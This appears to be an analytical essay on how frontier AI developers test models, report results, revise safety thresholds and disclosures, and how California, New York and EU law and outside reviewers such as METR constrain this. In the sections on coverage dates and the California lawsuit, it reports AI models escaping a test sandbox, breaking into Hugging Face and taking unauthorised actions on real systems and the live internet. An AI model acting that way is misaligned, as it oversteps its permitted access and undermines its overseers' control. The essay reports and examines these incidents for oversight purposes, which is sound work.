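A model keeps changing until its release and often afterwards, so a developer has to choose which checkpoint to test. OpenAI's framework lets the company pick "an appropriate checkpoint" if it thinks a model could be dangerous during development.

Astra shows how the tested model can differ from the released one without any trickery. OpenAI first found signs of Critical capability in early August, and some of Astra's training was still going on in mid-August, so those first results probably describe an earlier version than the one it released in September. This did no harm, because the earlier version was already capable enough to trigger the threshold. The gap would have been dangerous if an early checkpoint had tested below the threshold, since later training could have added the missing ability. *Path to Astra* doesn't identify the checkpoints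 behind its scores, so readers can't check how close they were to the released model.

A model can also change after release while keeping its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI scored at launch. The GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's card may therefore differ from the GPT-5.6 Sol in its own card. A criterion such as "no less safe than the previous model" would let a developer choose which version of the previous model to compare against.

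How hard testers try can matter even more than which version they test. On TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, models did up to 59% better when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports no sign of a plateau. A developer that wants a low score can therefore stop early. OpenAI's framework acknowledges the general problem by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

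Testers can also do too few runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the TLO attack in none of ten runs, and the paper lists its success rate as below 5%, but ten runs can't establish that. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 26% would still do so about 5% of the time. If the criterion requires only that the model not complete the attack, a developer can improve its chances of passing by doing fewer runs, even if it records them all honestly.

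### Results with safeguards and without them

Suppose the developer in the running example promises that "the model" will not solve more than 10 of 50 hazardous tasks. It solves 12 without safeguards but only 3 with them, because it then refuses most of the tasks. Both scores are accurate, and the developer didn't specify which one counts.

A model's score without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or bypassing its protections, while its score with safeguards shows what a user could do through the normal product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that developers rarely reported both scores.

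| Model | Dangerous-capability results with safeguards | Results without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 | No | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No |

Leaving out one set of results is not always self-serving. Anthropic reported the less flattering results, from a low-refusal version of its model, although it didn't say how often that version still refused. Google's choice was more troubling because its published results reflected safeguards that customers could remove. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which Bowen and colleagues say made removing the safeguards trivial. Even the label "without safeguards" can mislead. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still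 refused requests.

OpenAI labelled its Astra results more carefully. It noted that the capability scores came from a configuration with special access for cyber-defence work, not from the default product. It also stated in the system card that the jailbreak tests leave out the extra protections it uses in production. Each figure is useful, but *Path to Astra* gives no measured success rate for attacks on the whole system an ordinary user would face, which is needed to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

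### Late, missing and edited reports

A developer that publishes its system card late can see how the public reacts to a model before deciding what to say about its tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its card, and DeepSeek-V3's card contained no safety evaluation, according to Bowen and colleagues. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, as is usual. But *Path to Astra* had declared the safeguards sufficient two days earlier and left many of the details to the card, so outsiders didn't see the fuller evidence in time to object before the release.

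A company might not publish a card for a model it never releases. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. If Anthropic had reported only on releases, it could have used Model 2 for its own research without disclosing it.

Developers also edit cards after release. OpenAI's log for the Astra card lists changes on three days in September 2026. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how the honeypot test related to that training and to Hugging Face. It added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and it removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench,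 a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. On 29 September it added material on a new product.

Correcting a misconfigured test is right, and logging these changes is far better than making them silently. But the log entries don't include the old HealthBench scores or the deleted chart, so a reader who wants them needs an archived copy of the card. A medical trial registry would have kept both versions. The caveats of 9 September matter more than the corrected scores, because OpenAI had already cited the honeypot result to support releasing Astra, and anyone who read the card on release day had to judge that result without the later explanation.

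### When there is no threshold

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Anthropic had no hacking threshold to interpret, so its framework required none for Mythos Preview, although that model did better on TLO. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judges that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but that definition did not bind Anthropic. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

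Anthropic was cautious anyway. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company held Mythos 5 back from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave the public Fable 5 instead, which has the same weights but broader filters. An Anthropic executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So a company can behave responsibly without a threshold, and OpenAI's threshold did not by itself make its safeguards adequate. But nobody can say whether Anthropic released Fable 5 too early by its own standards, because its policy set no criterion for the safeguards a model with those abilities needed.

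*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for a model's rate of full completions on TLO was above zero. The confidence interval is meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the matter. The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs registered in advance.

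As written, this precaution doesn't work. The lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, the type the paper specifies, is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One completion in ten runs gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.25%, so the result would still depend on a single run. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would solve the problem. One completion in ten would then not be enough, but GPT-5.5's two, whose interval starts at 2.5%, would still trigger the safeguards.

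Developers would also need to know which set of runs counts. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the threshold were a majority of runs, the model would have met it only in the second result.

### Correcting an old assurance

Changing a verdict afterwards isn't always retrofitting. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic withdrew an assurance it had given in February, after discovering that some of its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 the company began releasing models with classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors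 talk to the models and give feedback for training, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out someone trying to make a known weapon.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have had a harmful use.

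The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It kept the same criterion and explained the previously unknown fact that had changed the rating. It also said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's search, in which a Claude model did most of the reading.

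Pre-registration would probably not have caught the gap, because a developer can't write a test plan for a platform it has forgotten. But a plan could require the developer to check that its safeguards are running everywhere people use the model, as well as that they work in tests.

The report disclosed less elsewhere. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and published the model's review of a section of the draft. The review called that section largely faithful but criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the report despite calling these criticisms fair.

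### What happens after the coverage date

The August report also shows how an accurately dated report can omit recent results. Anthropic published it on 14 August, but it covers the period only to 15 July. That 30-day gap is the longest the company's rule allows. Two important disclosures came between those dates. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the dates of both disclosures.

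Anthropic took these events into account despite the coverage date. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cited recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. But it attributed the change to greater uncertainty, and thought that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the Institute's test when it published the report, so the new rating allowed for evidence that the company had not examined.

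A less scrupulous developer could use the same rule to omit a result. If a model failed a test on 16 July, a report covering the period to 15 July could truthfully leave it out. The next report might not appear for six months, so unless the developer disclosed the failure elsewhere, readers could wait until mid-February 2027 to learn of it. Because the developer would also have some choice over when to publish, it could set the coverage date just before a result it disliked.

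Mowshowitz says that a 30-day gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Company accounts have a similar gap between the end of the financial year and publication, and accounting rules require companies to disclose important events during that gap. A risk report could likewise end with a dated list of significant results that arrived after the coverage date. Staff wouldn't need to analyse them in full and would still avoid the last-minute rewriting that the coverage date is meant to prevent.

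## Law and outside review

No law in California, New York or the European Union forbids an AI developer from changing a safety criterion after it has seen a result. All three jurisdictions mostly require the developer to disclose the change, and California allows 30 days for that. Ordinary laws against fraud and forgery cover false dates, but a prosecutor has to find out about them first. Outside reviewers might notice a false date, but they usually see a developer's detailed criteria only after the results exist.

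### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main section, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, when it applies safeguards and what prompts an update. The law sets no thresholds of its own. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini.

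Four of the law's duties affect the order of criterion and result:

- A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable.
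- If it blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

Under these rules, the developer in the earlier example could fail its 20% limit on 3 March, raise the limit to 30% on 10 March and release the model on 12 March. It would have until 9 April to publish the new limit. Before then, it might report that the model was "within our threshold", which would be true under the new limit but would mislead anyone who had read only the old one. The state's attorney general could argue that this broke the ban on misleading statements. The developer would reply that it had acted in good faith and that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change. The statute doesn't settle whether a developer may rely on a limit it has not yet published.

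Legislators added the good-faith exception late. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

The duty to keep records covers only what a developer removes from published documents, not test logs, so a developer could delete the log of the 3 March test without breaching it. The law may do more about forward-dating through its whistleblower protections, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the state's Labor Code. The engineer who ran a test would recognise a false entry in an internal log that outsiders cannot see.

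SB 53 also lets developers make binding promises. If a company promised in its framework that no new limit would apply to a model it had already tested, breaking that promise would break the law. The company could still delete the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the deletion. But the law also gives developers a legal reason to promise as little as possible.

### New York and the European Union

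New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after a model's deployment ended. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced much of it with language based on SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

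The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must send the European Commission's AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days of approving it, with a dated log of what changed and why. They must also give the office a report on each model by the time it is released, and keep records of their evaluations for at least ten years.

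| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Disclosure of a changed framework | To the public within 30 days | Largely follows California | To the AI Office within five business days |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
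| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Bars changing a criterion after a result | No | No | No |

Of these laws, the EU's comes closest to pre-registration, because it requires a developer to describe a tier of dangerous ability before it has a model at that tier. But a developer could raise its limit two days before a release, notify the AI Office after the release, and still meet the five-day deadline. The office would then hold dated copies of both versions, which are better evidence than a web page the developer controls.

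Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe €300 million in the EU, while California could reach that sum only by proving hundreds of violations. The European Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information in response to a request, which would cover a falsely dated test log.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check what they say. According to the report, California still has to decide how much detail a framework must contain. Without more detail, those bodies may have little to check.

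### Complaints so far

The Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over two sets of releases. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said it had clarified the disputed wording in the safety report it released with the model. The same report gave the verdict that depended on that clarification. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

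OpenAI said in its defence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Even if OpenAI interpreted the criterion correctly, the criterion depended on an ability that nobody had settled how to measure.

The September complaint, a simpler one, was about unpublished risk tiers. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework that SB 53 requires, in which it said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of the 12 tiers, Forlini reports. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework,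 and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, though mainly over something else. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

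California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He filed suit on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

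OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit shows how much a subpoena can add to the public record. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. An investigator looking for a forward-dated test would need far more than that, because the record that reveals it might be one job log among thousands.

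Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. California courts can also count violations by the number of misleading messages or recipients, which could make the total far larger.

No public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

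### When a false date becomes a crime

Putting the wrong date on a document is not a crime by itself. Prosecutors generally have to show that somebody meant to deceive, and some offences also require a link to an official inquiry. Several existing laws would fit a falsely dated safety evaluation:

- California makes it a felony to prepare a false or "ante-dated" record with the intention of passing it off as genuine in a trial or official inquiry.
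- New York punishes false entries in a company's own records if the person making them intends to defraud. The offence becomes a felony if the aim includes committing or hiding another crime.
- US federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for falsifying a record to obstruct or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even one that has not begun. This offence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also led to the two-day rule for reporting stock options.
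- Britain's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 treats a document as false if it purports to have been made on a date when it was not. That covers backdating and forward-dating equally.

Suppose the developer's staff write the 30% limit on 5 March, date it 20 February and put it in the company's files. This could already be an offence in New York if they meant to defraud investors or customers. The Californian offence would require that they intended to use the document in an inquiry. If the company dates the new limit correctly, none of these laws on falsified records applies, however convenient the limit is for the company.

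In the stock-option cases, liability depended largely on concealment. A company could legally grant options at an earlier, lower share price if it disclosed this and recorded the cost. Prosecutors charged Gregory Reyes, former chief executive of the network equipment maker Brocade, because false dates had kept that cost out of the company's accounts. An appeals court overturned his first conviction, but a second jury convicted him in 2010, and he received an 18-month sentence.

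The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, without having to prove intent. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly including material on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

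Neither report mentions false dates. But the FTC can ask for drafts and logs that the public never sees, and anyone who altered them to influence the inquiry would risk prosecution under the federal law on falsified records. The FTC itself usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it.

### A threshold in a stock-market filing

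Anthropic made one of its most important safety statements of 2026 in a document for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes every version with its filing date. The company can amend the text but can't quietly replace an old version, so the SEC's archive works much like a transparency log run by a third party.

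Zinner compared the wording on AI-driven research in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, with that in the next two versions. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not by its current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

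The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict this. Anthropic said there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold just by expecting the pace of progress to double. The card covers only one model, and the company did not think that model was close to replacing its research staff. A company whose current models had sped up progress by a factor of 1.8, and which expected its next ones to raise this to 2.1, could meet the threshold before any existing model did.

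Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too. This liability applies to the text as it stands when the registration becomes effective. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was not yet effective on 10 November, according to its cover. Securities fraud laws also cover statements made while a company is still offering its shares.

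American law shields many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Even so, an honest forecast about future models is not a false statement merely because it turns out wrong. An investor would have to show that Anthropic did not believe the forecast or made it misleading by leaving out facts.

That would be difficult to judge from outside. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR has said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing on forecasts for future models. The SEC's archive proves when Anthropic announced the determination, and the threshold's wording dates from July, but neither shows when staff first expected progress to double.

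Securities law also protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. It gives a company reason to disclose a risk early, since investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. This may help explain why the determination appeared in the filing, although Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. But a company selling shares wants to look like a sound investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the October version played down the danger from AI "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly.

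### What outside reviewers see

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

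Much of METR's criticism concerned an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative.

A single missing answer can change the result of a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 say no while one doesn't answer. If the company counts the missing answer as a no, the 95% upper bound on the share of employees who would say yes is 13.9%. If it leaves that person out, the bound is 14.6%, and if it counts the missing answer as a yes, the bound is 21.6%. A rule for missing answers, written before the survey, would prevent the company from choosing among these figures. Evaluators face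 the same problem when they decide how to score a test run that crashes.

METR published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. This kept the original fault on record after Anthropic had agreed to fix it. METR also thought the public version of the August risk report understated how much research had accelerated. It published that review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report and five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

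Government bodies have other kinds of access:

| Reviewer | What it knows about the criterion | When it learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | The published policy, and the argument Anthropic has written | After Anthropic has assessed it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests, which it designs itself | As it runs them, sometimes before release |
| EU AI Office | The framework, within five business days of approval | By the model's release, in the developer's report |
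| California's Office of Emergency Services | The published framework | In summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

None of these arrangements routinely gives a reviewer the developer's full criterion before results exist. The AI Office comes closest, but a signatory can describe a risk tier in advance and still choose the exact test and pass mark later. The UK institute can show that it chose its own tests before it had results, but not when a developer chose a limit. It also generally depends on the developer's cooperation for access.

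An evaluator working inside the company could close more of this gap. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic intends to host embedded evaluators. If such an evaluator received the plan before a test and could see every job that staff ran on the model, they could also detect rehearsals, which a timestamp cannot reveal. To be of much use to the public, they would need the right to report their findings without the company's approval.

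### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers could presumably keep writing their own. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, so the developer could no longer clear its own model by loosening its own limit. But the regulator could still adjust its standard to suit the model under review unless it published the passing threshold before seeing the results.

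The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. That liability wouldn't depend on whether a developer met its own criterion, so rewriting the criterion would offer less protection. Transformer's account of the three proposals mentions no duty to register a criterion before testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. At its pace from January to September 2026, Anthropic would launch about 20 more models in that time.
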